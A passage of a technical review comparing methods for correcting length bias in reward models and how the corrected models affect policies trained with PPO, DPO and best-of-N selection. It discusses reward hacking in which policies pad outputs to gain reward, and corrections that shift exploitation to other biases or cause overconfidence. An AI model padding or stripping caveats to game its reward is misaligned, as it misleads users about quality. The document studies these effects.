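| FsfairX | Calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% | 41.7% |
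| FsfairX | Neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% | 63.4% |
| GRM | None | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 54.9% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 89.1% | 25.7% |
| GRM | Calibration | 90.6% | 88.4% | 88.7% | 52.7% |
| GRM | Neurons | 90.2% | 89.4% | 89.1% | 51.7% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method does not raise accuracy in one group by lowering it in the other. On FsfairX, this was because the method changed almost nothing, and the length bias remained. On GRM, which had little length bias, it moved the share of longer preferred responses a few points closer to half without reducing accuracy. The method looks harmless in these tests, but there is little evidence yet that it can correct a strong bias. The paper compares it only with other methods that need no retraining.

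### ODIN against length balancing

Bu and colleagues compared ODIN with Singhal and colleagues' method of balancing lengths in 10-token bins. The table shows preference accuracy, with the rank correlation between length and reward in brackets.

| Test data and starting model | Ordinary | Length balancing | ODIN | Prompt-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 62.2% (0.51) | 59.1% (−0.11) | 57.9% (−0.07) | 63.2% (−0.02) |
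| WebGPT, Vicuna-13B | 63.3% (0.27) | 57.6% (−0.04) | 58.7% (0.23) | 62.9% (0.22) |
| WebGPT, Llama-3-8B | 64.5% (0.44) | 61.0% (0.12) | 60.2% (−0.13) | 63.3% (0.26) |
| RM-static (dialogue) | 63.4% (0.66) | 63.3% (0.32) | 63.1% (0.23) | 65.1% (0.32) |
| Stack | 60.7% (0.36) | 54.2% (−0.05) | 54.4% (0.10) | 59.1% (0.20) |

Neither ODIN nor balancing is clearly better. Balancing was more accurate in three tests and ODIN in two, and the difference was never much more than a point. Balancing lowered accuracy on WebGPT by 3.2 to 5.7 points, less than the 8.9 points in 2023, perhaps because the starting models were better.

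Both methods lowered accuracy in all five tests. Bu and colleagues attribute this to suppressing length on prompts where it matters, and they support the claim with separate failure rates for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data. These names are misleading because a pair counts as length-sensitive if its chosen response is longer and as length-neutral if its chosen response is shorter, whatever the prompt asks for. Failures on length-sensitive data would rise even if a model merely stopped using length as a shortcut, so the rise that Lamparth and colleagues cite is not evidence of harm on prompts that call for long answers.

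Converting the failure rates for WebGPT and Vicuna-7B to accuracies gives a different picture of the loss:

| Reward model | Chosen longer | Chosen shorter | Mean of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% |
| Length balancing | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| ODIN | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| Prompt-adaptive | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |

On a test set split evenly between the groups, balancing would have gained one point and ODIN would have lost 0.3, so most of the measured loss on WebGPT seems to come from the test set's imbalance. The same may be true of the 6.5 points that balancing lost on Stack. The ordinary model scored 60.7% there, barely above the 59.6% that always picking the longer response scored in Singhal and colleagues' Stack data. The claim about accuracy therefore has little support, though some prompts may still call for longer answers.

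The closest comparison between post-hoc calibration and a data change is indirect. Huang and colleagues measured how much a reward model's evaluation of a language model changes when the language model is prompted to be concise or verbose. The evaluation changed by 30.0% for FsfairX, 15.3% for OffsetBias (the retrained version of FsfairX), and 10.1% for FsfairX after calibration. Calibration reduced the change more than retraining did, but they fitted the calibration curve to the same responses used in the test, and the measure doesn't show whether either model kept its accuracy.

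### Letting the prompt set the weight of length

Bu and colleagues' remedy is to keep the length output that ODIN discards and add a third output, which reads only the prompt and sets a weight:

reward = quality + weight(prompt) × length output

Suppose a short answer leads by 0.3 points on quality and a long one leads by 0.5 on length. The long answer wins by 0.2 if length has a weight of 1, but the short one wins by 0.2 if the weight is 0.2. Bu and colleagues intend the weight to be high for open-ended requests, such as "Explain to me like I'm five", and low for questions with a specific answer, such as what makes garlic taste spicy. The extra outputs add 0.75% to the scoring time per response.

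The prompt-adaptive model was 1.9 to 5.3 points more accurate than the length-balanced model across the five tests. However, it was less accurate than the ordinary model in three of them, and its scores still had a correlation with length of 0.20 or more in every test except WebGPT with Vicuna-7B. Part of its lead over length balancing probably comes from using length on test sets where longer responses tend to be preferred. Its mean accuracy of 61.5% across the two groups suggests that length doesn't explain the whole lead, at least on WebGPT.

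A harder problem is that the model learns the weight from the same labels as the rest of its parameters. If raters reward padding on one topic, the weight for that topic will rise, just as it would if the topic needed detail. Bu and colleagues checked the weights on questions from four online forums, including academia and legal advice. The model relied more on length where human ratings correlated more with length, but those ratings may contain the same bias. Prompts that ask for a long or short answer would be a better test.

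### Named features and combined methods

All these methods correct only for features the developer has chosen to measure. Calibration can handle features other than length. Huang and colleagues gained 1.9 points on RewardBench by calibrating for headers, lists and bold text. Correcting for length also affects features correlated with it. After length calibration, the share of FsfairX's preferred responses that had more paragraphs than the rejected response fell from 57.4% to 44.1%. But length calibration would not correct for a stock phrase unrelated to length. Random negatives and ties, as in *RRM*, can discourage such cues, but they correct for length less directly.

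*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model could in theory separate out unmeasured biases by comparing several raters, but not a bias that all the raters share. Length bias may be shared in this way, and the paper's experiments don't test it.

A developer can also combine a data change with one of these methods, though there is little evidence on such combinations. In the experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, adding a length penalty to balanced sampling improved the final policy, but its effect on the reward model's accuracy and length correlation is unknown.

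Calibration would add the least compute to a data change, since it needs no further training. The curve should be fitted to the retrained model's scores, because subtracting the old model's curve would remove the same length effect twice.

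## Checking the result on a trained policy

A reward model can pass every test on held-out pairs and still push a policy towards longer outputs. On held-out pairs, the reward model only has to rank responses that people or other models have already written. During training, the policy writes new responses and shifts towards whatever scores well, which includes longer responses if the reward model still rewards length after the correction.

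Lamparth and colleagues give the standard result that the ideal policy under PPO's objective writes each response with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Suppose a corrected reward model still gives a padded answer 0.1 points more than its concise version. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the padded answer has only a 0.525 probability of winning, which a test on 300 pairs could easily miss. With a β of 0.04, the value that Singhal and colleagues used, the same 0.1 points multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the concise one by e^2.5, or about 12. Actual training usually stops short of this ideal but moves in the same direction.

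Best-of-N selection also amplifies any remaining preference for length. If length and reward are jointly normal among the responses to a prompt, the selected response is longer than average by the length correlation times 1.42 standard deviations of length for N = 8, and times 2.34 for N = 64. With a correlation of 0.35, the lowest that random pairing achieved, and a standard deviation of 50 tokens, best-of-8 adds about 25 tokens and best-of-64 about 41.

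A better set of held-out pairs would not show whether a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that three kinds of correction can produce identical scores on a fixed set of responses, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response: one that works, one that makes the policy exploit a different bias, and one that overshoots. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared without another taking its place.

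### Setting up the comparison

A developer needs at least two policies, one trained with the original reward model and one with the corrected version. Both should start from the same model, train on the same prompts for the same number of steps, and answer the same held-out prompts. The developer can then compare the policies' output lengths and their length-controlled win rates (the share of comparisons each policy wins, adjusted for differences in length).

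Identical settings don't guarantee equally strong training. Doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β, and a correction can change the spread of the scores. If the spread shrinks, the policy stays closer to its starting point, so its outputs may get shorter even if the balance between length and content in the scores hasn't changed. When Singhal and colleagues tripled β to 0.12 without changing the reward model, WebGPT outputs fell from 230 tokens to 120. Rescaling both reward models' scores to the same spread within prompts before training would remove much of this difference.

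The number of training steps matters too. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Reward kept rising after step 150, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval 2. By step 150, GRPO, a relative of PPO, had already cut the average output length from 3,147 to 1,756. Since training with an uncorrected reward model can shorten outputs this much, both policies need to be compared with the starting policy as well as with each other.

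Best-of-N selection is a useful first check because it needs less compute than PPO, which took about 32 GPU-hours per run in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies, using either best-of-N or policy training.

### PPO with the 2023 reward models

Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with their balanced, randomly paired and truncated reward models. They generated 500 responses from each policy. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared these with responses from standard PPO, which used the uncorrected reward model. A win rate above 50% favours the correction. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

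| Dataset | Reward model | Length correlation | Output tokens | Win rate over standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Uncorrected | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Length balancing | −0.13 | Blank | Blank |
| WebGPT | Random pairing | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT | Truncation | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack | Uncorrected | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack | Length balancing | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | Random pairing | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
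| Stack | Truncation | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| RLCD | Uncorrected | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | Length balancing | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Random pairing | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD | Truncation | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

Balancing worked best on Stack. Its outputs were shorter on average than even the starting policy's 203 tokens, yet they won 57% of comparisons. The annotators may have favoured longer answers, which would have made this win harder. On RLCD, balancing shortened the outputs by 12 tokens but lost to standard PPO. The WebGPT entry is blank, and Singhal and colleagues use the same mark elsewhere for runs in which PPO failed to raise the reward. That probably happened here too, since the balanced WebGPT reward model was barely more accurate than guessing.

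Random pairing shortened WebGPT outputs by 91 tokens without a significant change in win rate. On Stack, it produced better outputs but not shorter ones. Both policies reached the 256-token limit there, and their lengths might have differed without it. On RLCD, random pairing made outputs longer and worse, although the length correlation had fallen from 0.67 to 0.43. The correlation can fall without any change in the reward for each extra token, which may have happened here.

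Reward models with a lower length correlation didn't reliably lead to shorter policy outputs. On WebGPT, policies trained with reward models whose correlations were 0.35 and 0.67 produced outputs of almost the same length. Among the three corrected RLCD reward models, the one with the highest correlation led to the shortest outputs, and the one with the lowest led to the longest. On Stack, outputs got shorter as the correlation fell, but only balancing shortened them much.

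Preference accuracy didn't reliably predict which policy was better either. The balanced Stack model was eight points less accurate than the uncorrected one, but annotators preferred the policy trained with it. On RLCD, random pairing kept accuracy at 80% but its policy lost, while truncation lowered accuracy to 77.2% and its policy tied.

A simpler possible explanation for the WebGPT result is that random pairing changed the spread of the reward model's scores. Singhal and colleagues got outputs of 128 tokens and the same 49% win rate just by rescaling the original reward model's scores during PPO. Their significance tests account only for the choice of prompts, and another PPO run could have given different results.

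### PPO with length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues also checked how much of the gain in reward came from longer outputs. They grouped responses by length into 20-token bins and compared the policies before and after standard PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so about 2% of the gain was independent of length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting outputs were already close to the length limit.

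They then replaced the reward model with a formula that uses only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1, regardless of content. The table gives each policy's win rate over the starting policy, with average output tokens in brackets.

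| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with length only, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight starting responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

PPO with a reward based only on length did about as well as PPO with a learned reward on all three datasets. So a policy's improvement over its starting point is little evidence that its reward model has learned anything about quality.

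The annotators' own length bias can't fully explain this. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses gave longer outputs than length-only PPO but much lower win rates. Removing the drift penalty also made outputs longer and less successful. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and other strange text, so the policy has to become more descriptive to reach the target. A length-only policy is a useful baseline for any correction because it shows how much a developer could gain without a reward model.

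### What a length-controlled win rate corrects

Raw win rates can rank policies in the wrong order. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) compares two DPO policies, one trained on a Skywork reward model's preferences and the other on preferences based on written criteria. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the Skywork policy had the higher raw win rate, 55.1% to 54.2%, but after an adjustment for style it was behind, 50.3% to 57.0%. The paper attributes the Skywork policy's drop to length, although style can also include formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports a similar reversal between PPO policies when win rates are controlled for length.

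AlpacaEval 2 makes its adjustment with a logistic regression, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) summarises. A language model judge compares two responses to each of 805 prompts. In simplified form, the regression is

log-odds that the policy wins = quality + c × length difference

The length-controlled win rate is the predicted win rate when the length difference is zero. Suppose quality is 0.1 and c is 0.003 per token. A policy whose outputs are 100 tokens longer than its opponent's wins about 60% of comparisons, and one whose outputs are 100 tokens shorter wins about 45%. Both have a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%.

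This corrects for the judge's average preference for longer outputs, but c also includes any advantage that longer outputs gained by being more informative. Removing c can penalise a policy for useful detail. It can also overrate a policy with short outputs by counting wins it might have had if it had written more. The adjustment doesn't correct for formatting, a confident tone or factual errors that the judge misses.

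*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) combines length-controlled scores from Arena-Hard-v2 with direct comparisons between policies and a second judge. Agreement among the three is better evidence than any one alone, although the two judges are language models and may share a bias. A few hundred human comparisons would be a stronger check, particularly on prompts that need detailed answers.

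### Policies trained with random negatives and ties

*RRM* tests its reward models through best-of-N selection and DPO. For DPO, Gemma-2-9b-it generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the policy was trained on the responses the reward model ranked best and worst. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters | MT-Bench |
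|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 | – |
| Best-of-8 | Random negatives and ties | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 | – |
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 | – |
| Best-of-64 | Random negatives and ties | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 | – |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| DPO | Random negatives and ties | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
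| DPO | Random negatives only | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

In the DPO comparison, random negatives and ties raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2.2, which is within the sampling error for 805 prompts. Most of the gain comes from the adjustment for length. The new policy's outputs won about as often as the ordinary policy's, although they were 29% shorter. That is a good result, but a more modest one than a 19-point rise in the raw win rate would be.

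The best-of-64 results are stronger, with raw win rate up 5.4 points and outputs 41% shorter. The selected responses averaged exactly 1,770 characters for both values of N, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Without the average length of unselected responses, it is unclear whether the corrected reward model favours longer answers, shorter ones or neither.

The variation in the size of the adjustment is hard to explain. Three of the policies trained or selected with random negatives and ties had average lengths between 1,723 and 1,770 characters, yet length control changed their win rates by −5.5, −0.2 and +9.2 points. The regression uses length differences on individual prompts, so policies with similar average lengths can get different adjustments. Still, the raw win rates and lengths are easier to trust here than the adjusted figures. *RRM* also describes its approach as equivalent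 to length-controlled AlpacaEval, since both are meant to keep only the preferences that length can't explain. Because of this shared assumption, the method is likely to do well on that metric.

Adding ties made little difference to the policy. Removing them lowered the length-controlled win rate by 0.8 points, left output length almost unchanged and raised the MT-Bench score slightly. ODIN produced shorter outputs and a slightly higher MT-Bench score than random negatives and ties did, but both of its win rates were lower.

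### Policies trained on rewritten responses

Kim and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter policies with PPO and compared them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model used for PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 16.97% | 25.71% | 2,061 |
| Existing reward model | 18.97% | 28.45% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 12.19% | 11.34% | 1,026 |
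| Plain language model, trained on the new pairs | 36.06% | 30.69% | 1,072 |
| Existing reward model, fully retrained | 37.18% | 32.55% | 1,118 |

Retraining the existing reward model almost doubled the policy's length-controlled win rate and nearly halved the length of the policy's outputs. The raw win rate rose by 4.1 points, so the length adjustment again accounts for most of the length-controlled gain. Any improvement is still surprising, because the retrained reward model scored about 50% on RewardBench.

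Shorter outputs alone can't explain the improvement. ODIN's reward model was also close to chance on RewardBench, and its policy wrote similarly short outputs, but that policy won less than half as often as the starting policy. Perhaps the rewritten pairs taught the reward model something useful that RewardBench doesn't measure. PPO may also have worked better with some reward models than with others. Repeating the runs with the reward models' scores on the same scale would help separate these explanations.

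Cai and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes with their length-instruction method, then used each to train a Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct policy with PPO. The table shows win rates, with average response length in brackets.

| Reward model size | Ordinary | ODIN | Length-instruction method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 38.28% (671) | 41.57% (343) | 44.06% (308) |
| 7 billion parameters | 40.31% (597) | 45.03% (336) | 49.26% (277) |

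The paper's method gave the shortest outputs and the highest win rates. However, the paper describes these win rates as comparisons with the model before preference training, and all of them are below 50%. Unless many comparisons ended in ties, even the best policy was no better than the model it started from. The correction may have limited the harm from PPO without making PPO worthwhile.

Their DPO results look better. Training policies directly on the new pairs raised the win rate over ordinary DPO by 11.8 to 21.8 points in four experiments and shortened the outputs each time. Adding length instructions to ordinary preference pairs also shortened the outputs, but it lowered the win rate in three of the four experiments. So shorter outputs alone don't explain the improvement, although these tests don't control for length and use a language model as the judge.

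Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-N selection to compare Crome, their rewriting method, with an ordinary reward model and one trained with random negatives and ties. GPT-4 judged responses to 2,985 RewardBench prompts.

| N | Crome wins / loses against ordinary | Crome wins / loses against random negatives and ties |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.08% / 13.85% | 28.03% / 14.13% |
| 8 | 34.32% / 17.24% | 34.36% / 17.19% |
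| 16 | 39.93% / 20.54% | 41.14% / 20.40% |
| 32 | 44.79% / 21.88% | 45.46% / 22.01% |

At every value of N, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, so its lead grew because there were fewer ties. It did equally well against both rivals, which suggests that training on random negatives and ties brought little improvement in this test. That is at odds with the best-of-N gains in *RRM*, although win rates against a third model can't fully replace a direct comparison. Srivastava and colleagues report no output lengths or length-controlled win rates for these results, so a preference for length could have helped or hurt Crome.

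### Accuracy and confidence after a length correction

A policy can write shorter answers and become worse in ways that a win rate doesn't show. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

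The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and gave fewer correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU didn't change. Without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting policy's levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes. The policy may have become overconfident because removing caveats is an easy way to shorten an answer.

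This experiment changed the reward rather than the preference data, so balanced or rewritten pairs may not have the same effect. Still, it is a reason for developers to measure factual accuracy and stated confidence alongside length. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend checking for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

Scores on tasks with known answers don't depend on a judge's preference for long or short responses. Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-N selection on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, and Crome outperformed both rival reward models across the values of N they tested. On a safety test, the responses it selected complied with fewer harmful requests while refusing harmless ones at a similar rate. Testing a policy trained on length-balanced data on tasks with known answers would show whether it has lost accuracy or has only stopped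 padding its answers.
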